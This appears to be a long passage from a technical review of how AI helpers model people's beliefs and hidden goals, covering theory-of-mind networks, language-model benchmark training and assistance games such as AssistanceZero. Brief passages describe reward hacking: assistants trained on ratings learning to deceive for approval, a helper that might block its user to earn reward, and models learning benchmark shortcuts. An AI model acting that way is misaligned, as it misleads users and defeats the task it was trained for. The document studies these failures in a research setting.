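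Merging works because different beliefs often lead to the same behaviour. With the costs above, Ana walks left if she is more than 0.95 sure that the coffee is there, walks right if she is less than 0.05 sure, and otherwise asks. If the helper only needs to predict that decision, it can replace the infinitely many possible values of her belief with three cases. Zeng and Doshi merge models whose complete plans are identical and add up their probabilities, and they prove that this leaves the best policy unchanged. For a three-step tiger game at level 2, merging cut the running time from 3 minutes 24 seconds to 11 seconds. For six steps, the solver took 22 minutes with merging and ran out of memory without it.

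A looser rule, which merges any models that choose the same action at the current step, cut the time from 22 minutes to three. This rule would be risky for Ana's helper because it would merge an Ana who wants coffee and missed the swap with an Ana who wants tea and noticed it. Both walk left, but they need different drinks. Zeng and Doshi assume that the other agent's preferences are known and only its beliefs are uncertain, which is seldom true of a helper's user.

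Tree search reduces computation by planning only from the current situation. *Towards Scalable and Robust Decision Making in Partially Observable, Multi-Agent Systems* (Schwartz, 2023) describes a planner that simulates possible futures and concentrates on the promising ones. The planner keeps a linked search tree for each level of reasoning, so it computes the other agent's plans only for situations that are likely to arise. It found better policies than one of the fastest earlier methods, did so up to 50 times faster, and could handle a problem with more than 88,000 states. Its main limitation is that it assumes the other agent reasons at one particular level.

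### Tracking second-order beliefs without planning

Much of this computation goes into planning, which a helper may be able to do without. Callaghan, Simmons and Admoni (2026), in *What Do You Think I Think?*, use an interactive POMDP only to track what a person believes about an AI learner, and never solve it for the best long-term policy.

In their task, a person teaches the learner a rule for sorting cards into two bins. The cards differ in colour, fill, number and shape, each with three possible values. A rule might put red cards in bin 1 and blue cards in bin 2, and allow green cards in either. The person sorts one card at a time. After each card, the learner makes a statement about its beliefs, and the person ends the session once they think it knows the rule.

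Teachers can easily overestimate what the learner has understood. Someone teaching the red-and-blue rule tends to keep placing red and blue cards and may neglect cards that would rule out a rule about shape. The teacher may also expect the learner's statements to be about colour. Callaghan and colleagues represent these two habits, which psychologists call the representativeness heuristic and confirmation bias, as distortions in how the modelled teacher interprets observations. The learner keeps several models of the teacher with different degrees of bias and gives more weight to those that predict the cards the teacher places.

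By default, the learner makes one statement about its own uncertainty, such as that it is unsure whether the rule is about colour. When it detects a large enough gap between what it believes and what the teacher seems to think it believes, it adds a second kind of statement. For example, it says that the teacher seems to want it to learn that the rule is about shape, but that fill is still possible.

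Callaghan and colleagues analysed the results of 30 of the 35 participants. Each participant taught three learners. One was the level-2 learner, and the other two had no model of the teacher and made statements only about their own uncertainty. So that these two would not say less than the level-2 learner, one gave two statements whenever the level-2 model would have done so, and the other gave two at random times. A level-1 learner would have behaved just like these two, because it could additionally model only the teacher's belief about the rule, and the teacher already knows the rule.

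Callaghan and colleagues measured how informative each card was compared with the best available. After two-statement feedback, people chose significantly more informative cards for the level-2 learner than for either of the other learners. After single statements, which were the same kind for all three, the level-2 learner and the one that borrowed its timing both received more informative cards than the one with random timing. It therefore seems to help to know when to say more, as well as what to say. People also rated the level-2 learner's feedback more useful, at 3.62 compared with 3.14 for each of the others.

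Other results were weaker. People placed somewhat fewer cards before successfully ending a session with the level-2 learner, but the overall difference between the three learners was only marginally significant. People's confidence, the time they spent choosing cards and the length of the sessions did not differ significantly between learners. Many said the learners were equally easy to teach or that they could not tell them apart. Callaghan and colleagues think the task was too simple for better teaching to save much time.

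### Training against partners that adapt

*NestRL* (Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues, 2026) leaves out the explicit belief update as well, and uses reinforcement learning to train an agent that behaves as if it reasoned at level 2. The researchers tested the agent in a version of the cooking game Overcooked, where two players have to prepare one of three dishes without talking. Each dish needs an ingredient from each player, so they fail if they choose different recipes. Each recipe is a separate equilibrium, and the rules don't favour any of them.

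Agents trained together tend to develop private signals. In one comparison, co-trained agents succeeded 100% of the time with their training partners and 18.75% of the time with new ones. Some new pairs failed even though both agents had learned to make the same dish.

NestRL trains one level at a time. The level-0 policies are fixed and designed by hand. Level-1 agents learn to cooperate with several of these policies, and so learn to adapt to their partner's behaviour. Biswas and colleagues then freeze the level-1 agents and train a level-2 agent with them. Because the level-1 agents adapt during play but no longer learn, they cannot invent a private code with the level-2 agent. Biswas and colleagues prove that no such code can develop if the level-0 policies contain none and every new agent learns the best possible response to all its partners. Real training only approximates the second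 condition.

They tested NestRL and five other designs with level-1 partners that the agents had not met. PACE explores in order to identify its partner, and LIAM learns to predict the partner's observations and actions. LIAMx is a variant of LIAM. LILI summarises the partner's behaviour in earlier episodes, and Generalist remembers earlier episodes without modelling the partner at all. The table gives their success rates:

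| Design | Trained with fixed partners | Trained with adaptive partners |
|---|---|---|
| NestRL | 63% | 82% |
| PACE | 56% | 83% |
| Generalist | 53% | 87% |
| LIAM | 50% | 70% |
| LIAMx | 35% | 92% |
| LILI | 44% | 68% |

Every design did better after nested training, although for PACE and LILI the improvement was not significant in tests across partners. Three of the other designs matched or beat NestRL's own design, so the results are mostly due to the training method. Even Generalist, which has no separate model of its partner, reached 87%. The same procedure produced both the training partners and the new partners, which gives nested training an advantage.

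In a harder version, each partner could make only some of the dishes. NestRL succeeded 77% of the time and the other methods between 28% and 41%, but in this version the other methods had trained only with fixed partners.

Level-1 agents learned to wait and see which recipe their partner chose. Level-2 agents, which trained with partners that wait, learned to go first. They committed to a recipe before their partner in about 80% of episodes, and when they led, the partner followed 84% of the time. In the harder version, they also learned to pick up an ingredient and watch how the partner reacted. If the partner could not use it, they switched in 61% of cases, though only 21% of those switches led to success.

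Twenty-five people then played two rounds of five episodes with NestRL and with PACE, which had trained only with fixed partners. The teams delivered the dish in 79.6% of episodes with NestRL and 52.0% with PACE. NestRL's success rate rose over the five episodes of a round, while PACE's stayed flat. People felt less time pressure with NestRL and rated it more adaptive, but not significantly more proactive.

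This is good evidence that practising with adaptive partners prepares an agent for people, but weaker evidence that the agent models what people think of it. People might well also follow an agent that always picked one recipe and stuck to it. Comparing the two agents would show how much the second level contributes. Biswas and colleagues also point out that their method assumes people adapt by reasoning about their partner, which people may not always do.

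### When a second level pays

The main requirement is that the user's view of the helper changes what she does. Çelikok and colleagues found such a case in a simple version of Twenty Questions, in which an AI system tried to guess a word by asking people whether other words were relevant to it. One version modelled each answer as depending only on the word in the question. The other modelled people as anticipating the system's next question and choosing their answers to steer it towards the target. Ten people each played 20 words with both versions. The second version did better, and the difference was significant after 12 questions. Users were told to help the system find the word as fast as possible, so they had good reason to take its behaviour into account.

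If the user thinks of the helper as an ordinary tool, or the interaction is about to end, a second level may add nothing. It can also be introduced too early. Sonu and Doshi, in *Bimodal Switching for Online Planning in Multiagent Settings*, consider agents that must infer each other's actions from changes in the world. These changes reveal little about the other agent while the observer is still unsure of the state of the world. Their agent therefore begins by planning as if it were alone, which takes much less computation, and starts to model the other agent later.

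The helper also has to guess the right level. If it assumes that Ana treats silence as confirmation when she has not thought about the helper at all, it will interrupt her unnecessarily. But it does not need to be certain, because one mistake does much more harm than the other. Suppose an interruption reduces utility by 0.3. If the helper keeps quiet and Ana trusts its silence, she walks the wrong way, which reduces utility by 2. If she doesn't trust its silence, she asks, which reduces utility by 0.1. The helper should therefore speak if it thinks the probability that she trusts its silence is above about 0.11. It can work this out with just two models of Ana and no long-term planning.

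## Learned predictors of other minds

Every model of Ana so far starts from a designer's assumption about how she plans. The alternative is to train a machine on many examples of agents acting, so that it learns to predict what they do next. The designer then doesn't have to decide whether people make softmax choices or how they discount the future, but the predictions can only be as good as the examples.

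### ToMnet

Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018), in *Machine Theory of Mind*, introduced the best-known early system of this kind, a neural network called ToMnet. It has three parts, which train together:

- **Character net:** reads an agent's past episodes, turns each one into a list of numbers and adds the lists up.
- **Mental-state net:** reads what the agent has done so far in the current episode, along with the character net's output, and produces a second list.
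- **Prediction net:** takes both lists and the current state of the world, and gives probabilities for the agent's next action and for the object it will end up taking.

For Ana, the character net would take her previous mornings as input, and the mental-state net would take the last few minutes. Training adjusts the numbers in both lists only to improve the predictions, so no number has to stand for "wants tea" or "missed the swap".

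ToMnet learned from simulated agents on 11 × 11 grids with walls and coloured objects. In each training example, it received some of an unfamiliar agent's behaviour and had to make a prediction about that agent, so that it would learn to predict new agents from little evidence.

In the simplest experiment, each agent chose among five actions with fixed probabilities. If an agent has taken an action n times out of N, the exact Bayesian probability that it will take that action next is

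(n + α) / (N + 5α)

where α is small in a population of agents that nearly always repeat one action. Rabinowitz and colleagues used populations with α between 0.01 and 3. After an agent has gone left once, the probability that it will go left again is 0.96 at α = 0.01 and 0.25 at α = 3. ToMnet came close to the exact answers without having the formula. However, it predicted agents from an unfamiliar population less well, because it had learned what to expect from the population it trained on.

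ToMnet also learned something like the naive utility calculus. In another population, every agent had a favourite object, but a fifth of them incurred a large penalty for walking. If an agent had once taken a long path to an object, ToMnet predicted it would head for the same object from anywhere. If the agent had taken the nearest object, ToMnet predicted it would probably do so again.

### ToMnet's false-belief test

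To create false beliefs, Rabinowitz and colleagues used agents that had to visit a marked square before taking their favourite object. When an agent reached the square, there was a 10% chance that the objects would swap places. The agent could see only two squares in each direction, so if the swap happened further away, it set off for the object's old position. The researchers gave ToMnet a view of the whole grid, trained it on 40 of these agents and tested its predictions on 40 others.

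The researchers then staged a version of the Sally-Anne test, in which the favourite object moved either within the agent's view or outside it. They report that ToMnet passed, having learned from behaviour alone that agents can act on false beliefs. With further training on the agents' beliefs, it could also state those beliefs, and it could infer from behaviour how much different agents could see.

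ToMnet might have passed the false-belief test by using a shortcut. The rule "if the swap is more than two squares away, the agent carries on as before" gives the right answers without representing any beliefs, and ToMnet could have learned it from the training examples, which included swaps at many distances. Using a different distance for each agent complicates the rule, but it is still about distance. A harder test would be to send the agent a message about a distant swap. An observer that tracks beliefs, unlike one that relies on distance, should then expect the agent to change course.

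A designer can add messages to Baker and colleagues' food-truck model by writing one more observation probability, while ToMnet would need new training examples.

### Predicting from remembered cases

Nguyen and Gonzalez (2021) built an observer on instance-based learning, a psychological theory of how people decide from experience. The observer's memory stores cases, each consisting of a situation, an action and its outcome. A case is easier to recall if it happened recently or often:

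strength = Σ (time since each occurrence)^(−0.5)

The value of an action is the average of its remembered outcomes, weighted by how likely the observer is to recall each one. Suppose Ana walked to the left cupboard on three days. One day ago and four days ago she found the drink she wanted, worth 2, and nine days ago she found nothing. The success has a strength of 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 and the failure 0.33. In the simplest version, the chance of recalling a case is proportional to its strength, so the observer recalls the success with probability 0.82 and values the action at 1.64. A plain average of the three outcomes would be 1.33. The full model adds random noise and a parameter that controls how much recall favours the strongest memory.

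Nguyen and Gonzalez's observer watched simulated agents that had learned by reinforcement learning to reach one of four objects. It estimated which object each agent preferred and then predicted what the agent would do in a new grid. When the preferred object was about as close as the alternatives, the observer identified the right object 60% of the time and predicted the right first step 55% of the time. When another object was at least four steps closer, these figures fell to 35% and 34%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. The agents themselves often took the wrong object in these harder grids, which made them difficult to learn from.

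The researchers also asked 198 people to make the same predictions, and found no significant difference between their average accuracy and the observer's. This is weak evidence that the observer reasons as people do, because the observer learned from 500 episodes per grid while people saw 20 in all, and because two predictors can have the same average accuracy while making different mistakes. People's accuracy also did not correlate significantly with their scores on questions about false beliefs and perspective-taking, so the task may not require much theory of mind.

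### Routines as short programs

People can often predict one another without thinking about minds. A driver, for example, only needs to know that pedestrians wait for the green light and then cross. *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (Jha, Huang and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea in a system called ROTE, which represents a person's routine as a short computer program.

ROTE uses a language model to write many Python programs that might explain a person's behaviour so far, then weighs them using Bayes' rule. Each program predicts one action at each step, and ROTE allows a small probability ε that the person does something else. If ε is 0.1 and there are six possible actions, a correct prediction multiplies a program's weight by 0.9 and a wrong one multiplies it by 0.02. A single mistake therefore reduces a program's weight by a factor of 45 relative to a program that got that step right.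 ROTE runs the most probable programs and combines their predictions.

Jha and colleagues compared ROTE with AutoToM, the inverse-planning system that uses a language model to choose its variables, and with a language model that predicted actions directly. The table shows each method's best accuracy across three small language models:

| Behaviour to predict | ROTE | Language model alone | AutoToM |
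|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted agents on a grid, several steps ahead | 52% | 34% | 20% |
| People on a grid, several steps ahead | 33% | 18% | 16% |
| Simulated household agents, next type of action | 54% | 33% | 5% |

These figures are weak evidence about inverse planning in general. AutoToM scored zero with two of the three language models, which suggests the models could not carry out its steps. The grid tests also favoured programs, because Jha and colleagues wrote the scripted agents as programs and asked the human players to act out the same ten routines.

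Overall, another group of people predicted the human players' next moves about as accurately as ROTE did. ROTE was better on some repetitive routines, such as moving up and down, but people were much better when the player had a goal, such as moving all the pink blocks to a corner.

ROTE's main advantage is speed over long sequences. Its first prediction is slower than asking a language model directly because it has to write the programs, but running them afterwards takes very little time. The other two methods have to call a language model for every step. The programs also work in new places. After observing an agent patrol one grid, ROTE could predict its patrol of another without writing new programs.

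Ana's helper faces a problem because different programs can fit the same routine. "Walk to the left cupboard" and "walk to where you last saw the coffee" predict the same steps every morning, but only the second gives the helper a reason to warn her about the swap. ROTE favours short programs, so it may choose the first.

Jha and colleagues acknowledge that ROTE predicts only actions. They suggest that if a belief is just a disposition to act in certain ways, a program that captures those dispositions also captures the belief. To correct Ana, a helper would still have to find her mistaken belief somewhere in the code. Requiring strict, rule-like programs also reduced accuracy in the household simulator, where agents could not see everything. Jha and colleagues think traditional inverse planning might suit such cases better.

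### A network with separate beliefs and wants

*Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* describes a network that estimates an agent's beliefs and wants in a form its designers can inspect and edit. Simulated pedestrians walk among 24 places, and each may wrongly believe that up to five places are closed. The network estimates a pedestrian's wants from ten earlier trips. It estimates beliefs by comparing those trips with five recent ones, since someone who has stopped visiting a favourite café may think it has closed. The part that predicts the destination receives only these two estimates and the current route.

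With half the route visible, the network predicted the right destination 36% of the time, compared with 35% for a Bayesian planner that had a good model of how the pedestrians moved. With the whole route visible, the network reached 56% and the planner 93%. The explicit estimates did not seem to reduce accuracy. When pedestrians had combinations of false beliefs that were absent from training, the network scored 34% at the halfway point, while a version that could bypass the estimates scored 28%.

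The network is weakest at predicting beliefs. It correctly labelled 76% of places as believed open or believed closed, but always answering "open" would be right at least 79% of the time, since no pedestrian thinks more than five of the 24 places are closed. Unlike that strategy, the network identified some of the places that pedestrians thought were closed.

A more serious problem is that the network's belief estimates have little effect on its predictions. When the designers replaced its estimate of a pedestrian's wants with a liking for one type of place, the predicted probability of going to that type rose by about 34 percentage points. When they edited the belief estimate to mark the pedestrian's actual destination as closed, the predicted probability of going there fell by only about two points. It should have fallen to zero, because these pedestrians never set out for a place they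 think is closed. A version without belief estimates predicted destinations about as well. A helper's designer could easily mistake the displayed beliefs for an explanation of the network's predictions.

Training also required a record of every simulated pedestrian's actual beliefs, and no such record exists for real people. The designers suggest using indirect evidence, such as whether people change their routes after an announcement that a service has closed.

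### Training language models on theory-of-mind questions

A language model can take in any situation that someone can describe in words. Engineers can use one inside an inverse planner, or train it directly with reinforcement learning to answer theory-of-mind questions. In this training, the model writes out some reasoning and an answer, a program checks the answer to assign a reward, and the model becomes more likely to produce the kinds of response that earned higher rewards.

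In *Do Theory of Mind Benchmarks Need Explicit Human-like Reasoning in Language Models?*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained versions of Qwen 2.5 in this way on 3,200 questions. Most came from Hi-ToM, a set of computer-generated stories in which five characters move an object between containers and leave the room one by one. The hardest questions are fourth-order, such as "Where does Oliver think Chloe thinks Lily thinks Avery thinks the tangerine is?" Training raised a seven-billion-parameter model's score from 41% to 84.5%, compared with 69% for the much larger GPT-4o.

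In *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind*, Sarangi and Salam (2025) trained a Qwen model of the same size and reached the opposite conclusion. They used Hi-ToM, the adversarially generated stories of ExploreToM, and FANToM, a set of conversations that people join and leave. Accuracy rose sharply on whichever kinds of question the model was trained on, from 27% to 91.5% on FANToM, for example.

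The two papers disagree largely because they tested transfer differently:

| Test | What differs from training | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth-order Hi-ToM (Lu and colleagues) | One more layer of belief | 18% | 94.5% |
| ToMi (Lu and colleagues) | Another set of generated stories about moved objects | 55% | 81% |
| ExploreToM in fuller prose (Lu and colleagues) | The wording of the stories | 41% | 77% |
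| Fourth-order Hi-ToM (Sarangi and Salam) | One more layer of belief | 34% | 94% |
| OpenToM (Sarangi and Salam) | New stories and new types of question | 59% | 57–62% |
| FANToM lists (Sarangi and Salam) | The form of the answer | 43% | 41–46% |

The ranges cover models trained on different combinations of the three datasets. Training helped when the new questions resembled the training questions, and otherwise made little difference.

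A shortcut here is a rule that gives right answers on a dataset because of how the dataset was built, but fails elsewhere. FANToM's list questions are a good way to detect one. The model was trained on questions about a conversation that had two possible answers, then had to list everyone in the same kind of conversation who knew a certain fact. A model that had learned to track who knew what could use that ability for both tasks. Lists are harder to get completely right, but if the model had learned to do this, training on FANToM should still have raised its list score. Instead, the score fell slightly.

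Sarangi and Salam see their fourth-order results as a sign of a shortcut, though these results look like the best evidence of transfer. They trained their model on first- to third-order questions, and it then scored 73% on first-order questions, 78% on second-order, 87% on third-order and 94% on fourth-order. The untrained model generally did worse on higher-order questions, as one would expect.

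Neither paper identifies the rule, but the structure of the stories suggests a possibility. In the simplest Hi-ToM story, everyone watches the object until the first person leaves, so the answer to a nested question is the object's location when whichever named person left first went out. A fourth-order question can name four of the five characters. If they are chosen at random, they include the first person to leave in 80% of cases, compared with 20% for a first-order question. A model that always gave the object's location at the first departure would therefore do better on deeper questions without considering anyone's beliefs.

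Lu and colleagues also found signs of shortcuts. As the accuracy of a model with 1.5 billion parameters nearly doubled, its responses became 88% shorter and contained very little reasoning. Training the larger model to reproduce correct answers, with no reward for reasoning, gave a slightly higher Hi-ToM score of 86.5%. But that method left the models almost unable to solve arithmetic problems, while reinforcement learning preserved this ability.

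The larger model's written reasoning does seem to contain useful information. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on fourth-order questions rose from 30.5% to 77% when Lu and colleagues gave it this reasoning with the concluding sentence removed. So reinforcement learning can teach a model to keep track of who saw what in stories like these, but there is much less reason to expect this to carry over to a user's kitchen.

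### Acting on beliefs as well as reporting them

A helper also has to use what it infers. *EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 300 tasks in a simulated household. Teams of AI agents have to put objects in the right places, but each agent has private information, can enter only some rooms and can send only a few messages. The researchers checked that agents could complete each task when they shared all the information before accepting it, and asked the agents at the end of each attempt what their teammates knew.

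On the harder half of the tasks, none of the seven models completed any task in all three attempts. Each model succeeded in between 3% and 8% of its individual attempts, while on average the models answered 45% of the questions about their teammates correctly. Google's Gemini-Pro had the widest gap between the two measures, answering 63% of the questions correctly and succeeding in 7% of its attempts.

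The zero is partly a result of how Juneja and colleagues made the tasks, because 90% of the examples they gave the task-writing program for the harder set were tasks that leading models had failed. On the standard set, models sometimes did better at the tasks than at the questions about beliefs. Gemini-Flash, for example, completed 42.5% of its attempts but answered only 27.5% of the questions correctly. The results show that how well a model answers questions about beliefs is a poor predictor of how well it acts on them, but they don't show that models always understand more than they can use. Newer models have since replaced the ones tested, so the scores are probably out of date.

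The mistakes are more informative for a helper's designer. Juneja and colleagues examined 40 failures and attributed 37 to poor handling of who knew what. One agent knew which cabinet the team needed but told its partners only after they had put the object on the wrong one. Another kept asking a partner to do something in a room the partner could not enter. Agents also finished jobs, such as opening the fridge, without telling the teammate who needed to know.

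### What a helper gains and loses

A learned predictor does most of its computation during training. Once trained, ToMnet predicts Ana's next step in one pass through a network, without the repeated planning that slows an inverse planner. A language model is slower than ToMnet, but it can use a remark such as "I slept badly" even if nobody listed sleep as a variable. Neither model depends on the assumption that Ana is rational.

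However, the helper may have no belief that anyone can inspect. If it hands Ana the wrong drink, its designer cannot easily tell whether it misjudged her taste or failed to infer that she had missed the swap. Adding a readable belief solves this only if the predictions depend on it, as the pedestrian network shows.

Unusual cases are a problem for learned predictors because they hardly affect training. If someone moves the coffee on one morning in a thousand, a predictor that ignores such changes loses at most 0.1 percentage points of accuracy. Rabinowitz and colleagues made swaps happen 10% of the time, which gave ToMnet far more examples than an ordinary kitchen would. A designer can add simulated swaps to a helper's training, but has to think of them first, just as the designer of an inverse planner has to include them in the model.

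One compromise is to use a fast predictor for routine behaviour and a slower model of beliefs when something unexpected happens. The helper then has to recognise which events call for the slower model. If Ana misses the swap, she walks to the left cupboard as she does every morning. Her behaviour would not prompt the helper to switch models, so it has to start considering her beliefs when it moves the coffee.

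## Assistance games: helping a user whose goal is hidden

A helper can use a model of Ana to infer what she probably wants and predict what she will probably do next, but the model doesn't specify what the helper should do. An assistance game covers both the user's behaviour and the helper's choice of action. It treats the user and the helper as two players who act in the same world and receive the same reward, which depends on a goal that only the user knows.

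Fern, Natarajan and colleagues (2014), in *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance*, called such problems hidden-goal Markov decision processes. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave the more general version, which consists of:

- a set of states, and transition probabilities T(s′ | s, aᵤ, aₕ) that depend on the user's action aᵤ and the helper's action aₕ
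- a set of possible goals θ, and a reward function R(s, aᵤ, aₕ; θ)
- a probability for each combination of starting state and goal
- a discount factor γ

The starting state and the goal θ are random, and only the user learns θ. At each step both players see the state, act, and see what the other did. Both try to maximise the discounted sum of rewards. The user's policy can depend on θ, but the helper's can depend only on what it has seen so far.

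In an assistance game, the helper shares the user's reward rather than copying it, so Ana's helper gains when Ana gets her coffee. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a robot could learn from people's morning behaviour that they want coffee, but nobody wants the robot to want coffee for itself.

### How a human model turns the game into a POMDP

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that finding the best pair of policies, one for each player, amounts to solving a single POMDP. Its hidden states are all the combinations of a world state and a goal, and the helper needs to track only the current state and its belief about θ. But using the best pair requires both players to agree on their policies in advance, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that nobody can program the human player.

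Fern and colleagues take the user's policy as given instead, and most later work on building helpers does the same. The user then becomes part of the helper's environment. The goal is the hidden part of the state, and each thing the user does is an observation that bears on it:

b′(θ) ∝ πᵤ(aᵤ | s, θ) × b(θ)

Here πᵤ is the human model, which gives the probability of each user action for each goal. The helper solves this POMDP to find its best response, the policy that earns the most reward when the user behaves as the human model predicts.

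Suppose Ana's helper can get out either the teapot or the coffee press while she walks to a cupboard. The right one saves her 1 unit of effort, and the wrong one adds 1 because she has to put it away. Before she moves, the two drinks are equally likely, so either choice is worth 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. If she knows about the swap, her first step will make the helper 0.88 sure of her drink. Acting then is worth 0.88 − 0.12 = 0.76, or 0.69 after discounting by 0.9, so the best response is to watch for one step and then act. The designer does not have to tell the helper to gather evidence, because evidence leads to more reward.

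Like the human models in most inverse reinforcement learning, this model cannot represent Ana missing the swap. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024) notes that earlier analyses assumed both players could see the whole state of the world. If Ana probably missed the swap, as in the earlier example, she wants coffee with probability 0.80 when she walks left. A helper that assumes she knows the true state will get out the teapot instead, which has an expected value of 0.20 − 0.80 = −0.60. Since the helper is already solving a POMDP, its designer can add her belief to the hidden state alongside her goal, but this makes the problem bigger.

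Even the simple version is hard to solve. Fern and colleagues proved that planning for a limited number of steps is PSPACE-complete, as it is for POMDPs in general, and that this holds even when every action has only one possible outcome. Their proof relies on users whose actions reveal almost nothing about their goals until it is too late to help, but real users usually reveal more.

Fern and colleagues also studied an easier case, in which the helper offers to do the user's next action. A correct offer earns a bonus of 1, and the user can ignore a wrong one without penalty. Compared with a helper that knows the goal, one that considers only the next step misses, on average, no more bonuses than the entropy of the goal distribution in bits. If the user is equally likely to want any of 1,024 folders, the entropy is 10 bits, so the helper misses at most 10 bonuses on average. Doubling the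 number of folders raises that limit by one. Helpers based on this approach substantially reduced people's work in two simple games and in finding folders on a computer.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, identify further special cases, in which the game becomes easy to solve because the user deliberately signals the goal in a single step. Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, give the first provably efficient learning methods for players who meet repeatedly.

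### Rewarding the result instead of the rating

Developers train most language-model assistants partly by reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare or rate the assistant's responses, a reward model learns to predict their judgements, and the assistant learns to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) argue that assistance games would avoid two drawbacks of this method.

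One problem with training an assistant on human ratings is that it rewards approval. A rater may score a response highly because it looks helpful, even if it isn't, and this can teach the assistant to deceive people. In an assistance game, the reward depends on whether the user's goal is actually met.

The other drawback is that ratings of single responses give the assistant no reason to stay uncertain about the goal. Suppose 70% of the people who ask an assistant to improve a paragraph want it shorter, and 30% want more detail. If raters judge only the next message, shortening the paragraph will please most of them, and a clarifying question may score badly because it leaves the paragraph unchanged. If the reward depends on the final paragraph, the question can increase the reward by revealing which change the user wants. Having raters judge whole conversations could avoid this drawback.

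The first drawback is hard to avoid, because training requires calculating the reward. This is easy in a simulation, where the program sets the goal and can check the result against it. With real people, nobody can look up θ, and asking them whether they are satisfied produces another rating. In practice, an assistance game therefore replaces the raters with simulated users whose goals are known. The helper will be useful to real people only if the simulated users act like them and want similar things.

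### A Minecraft house with a secret blueprint

According to Laidlaw and colleagues, most earlier assistance games had around ten possible goals or fewer, such as collecting lemons or gemstones in a small grid. They built a much larger game in a simplified version of Minecraft, a video game in which players build with blocks.

The user and the helper share a space of 11 × 10 × 10 locations, each of which is empty or contains one of nine types of block. At each step a player can move, place a block, break a block or do nothing. More than 20,000 actions are possible, though usually only a few are available at once. The user has a blueprint of a house and the helper does not. More than 10⁴⁰⁰ blueprints are possible, and the helper never saw the test houses in training.

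If all the blueprints were equally likely, the entropy would be about 1,330 bits. That is several times the number of blocks a simulated user places or breaks when working alone, so a helper would learn too slowly to be very useful. Real houses have flat floors, straight walls and matching corners, so a helper can infer a lot about the blueprint from a few blocks. The helper needs to know very little about the blueprint for some jobs, such as digging the foundation, but a lot for adding decorations.

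The reward is the reduction in the number of actions still needed to finish the house. A correct action by either player earns 1 and an incorrect one loses 1, so the rewards over a game add up to both players' total progress. The reward therefore does not include the user's effort, and the helper saves effort only because two builders get further in the time available.

Laidlaw and colleagues first tried PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that directly adjusts a policy to favour actions that led to more reward. The helper learned to do almost nothing. An untrained helper places nearly all its blocks wrongly, so it first learns to stop placing blocks. Later rewards are too noisy to correct this, because they also depend on what the user did and because even a sensible guess about the house is often wrong.

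Rewarding the helper only for the blocks it placed made it slightly more active. However, Laidlaw and colleagues warn that this is no longer an assistance game and could be dangerous, since the helper might earn more reward by stopping the user from placing blocks and placing them itself.

### How AssistanceZero works

PPO has to learn what the user is building and how to help from the same noisy reward. AssistanceZero learns the two separately. It extends AlphaZero, an algorithm that plays chess and Go by searching through possible continuations. This search requires the next state and reward for each move. A helper can't determine either in advance, because the next state depends on the user's action and the reward depends on the hidden blueprint.

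AssistanceZero therefore uses a neural network that reads the game so far and produces four kinds of output, called heads:

- **Policy head:** how promising each of the helper's actions looks.
- **Value head:** how much reward the players can expect from here on.
- **Goal head:** the probability of each type of block at each location in the finished house.
- **User-action head:** the probability of each action the user might take next.

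No computer could use Bayes' rule to update a probability for each of 10⁴⁰⁰ blueprints, so the network's goal head learns to estimate the result. It gives a separate probability for each location, so it cannot represent links between locations. This limitation matters little because the reward is calculated separately for each block and the network revises its estimates for every location after each new action.

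To choose an action, the helper runs a tree search, which repeats these steps many times:

1. From the current situation, pick the action with the highest value of Q + c × p × √N / (1 + n). Q is the action's average result in the search so far, p is its probability from the policy head, n is how often the search has tried it, N is the total number of tries and c is a constant. The second term favours promising actions that the search has seldom tried.
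2. Draw a user action at random, using the probabilities from the user-action head, and work out the new state.
3. Estimate the reward by averaging over the goal head's probabilities. If a location is empty and the goal head gives stone a probability of 0.7, placing stone there is worth 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.
4. Continue until the search reaches a situation it has not seen before. Estimate the value of that situation with the value head, and update Q for the actions that led there.

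The helper then favours the actions that the search tried most often.

Training alternates between playing games with a simulated user and adjusting the network. The policy head learns to imitate the search results, and the value head learns to predict the rewards that followed. The other two heads learn from the actual blueprint and the user's actual actions, which the simulation records, so every step provides a clear training signal for them, even if it earned no reward.

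Laidlaw and colleagues tested the helpers on 1,000 games with a simulated user that imitates human players:

| Helper | House completed | User's place and break actions | Share of house built by helper |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| PPO | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
| Best version of PPO | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |
| AssistanceZero, no search after training | 80.2% | 158 | 27.3% |

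The last row matters for how much computation a helper needs while working with a user. The search improves the network during training, and the policy head can then choose actions without it, so all the computationally heavy planning can happen before the helper meets a user. The helper still needs memory, though. In a smaller test without the part of the network that carries information from one step to the next, the helper's contribution fell to about zero, as one would expect if its belief about the house comes from the history of the game.

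### Which human models predict real players

A helper that responds optimally to an unrealistic model of a user may be useless to a real user, so Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight models of human behaviour. They recorded five people building houses in 18 sessions. Participants built alone in half the sessions and had an experienced player as their helper in the other half.

Two of the models maximise reward. One was trained with PPO, in a way that approximates softmax choice, and the other with AlphaZero. Three imitate the recordings and were trained on the solo sessions, the helped sessions or both. The other three use a method called piKL, which combines each imitator with a tree search that looks for reward but favours actions a person would likely take.

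The table shows prediction accuracy as cross-entropy, the average of −log(the probability the model gave to what the player actually did). Lower is better. The figures are for people building alone.

| Human model | Cross-entropy | House completed after 3 minutes | After 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 12.23 | 79% | 100% |
| AlphaZero | 6.85 | 82% | 100% |
| Imitation, solo sessions | 2.11 | 8% | 58% |
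| Imitation, helped sessions | 2.13 | 10% | 71% |
| Imitation, all sessions | 1.89 | 9% | 71% |
| Imitation plus planning, solo sessions | 2.18 | 25% | 82% |
| Imitation plus planning, helped sessions | 2.25 | 26% | 92% |
| Imitation plus planning, all sessions | 1.98 | 26% | 91% |
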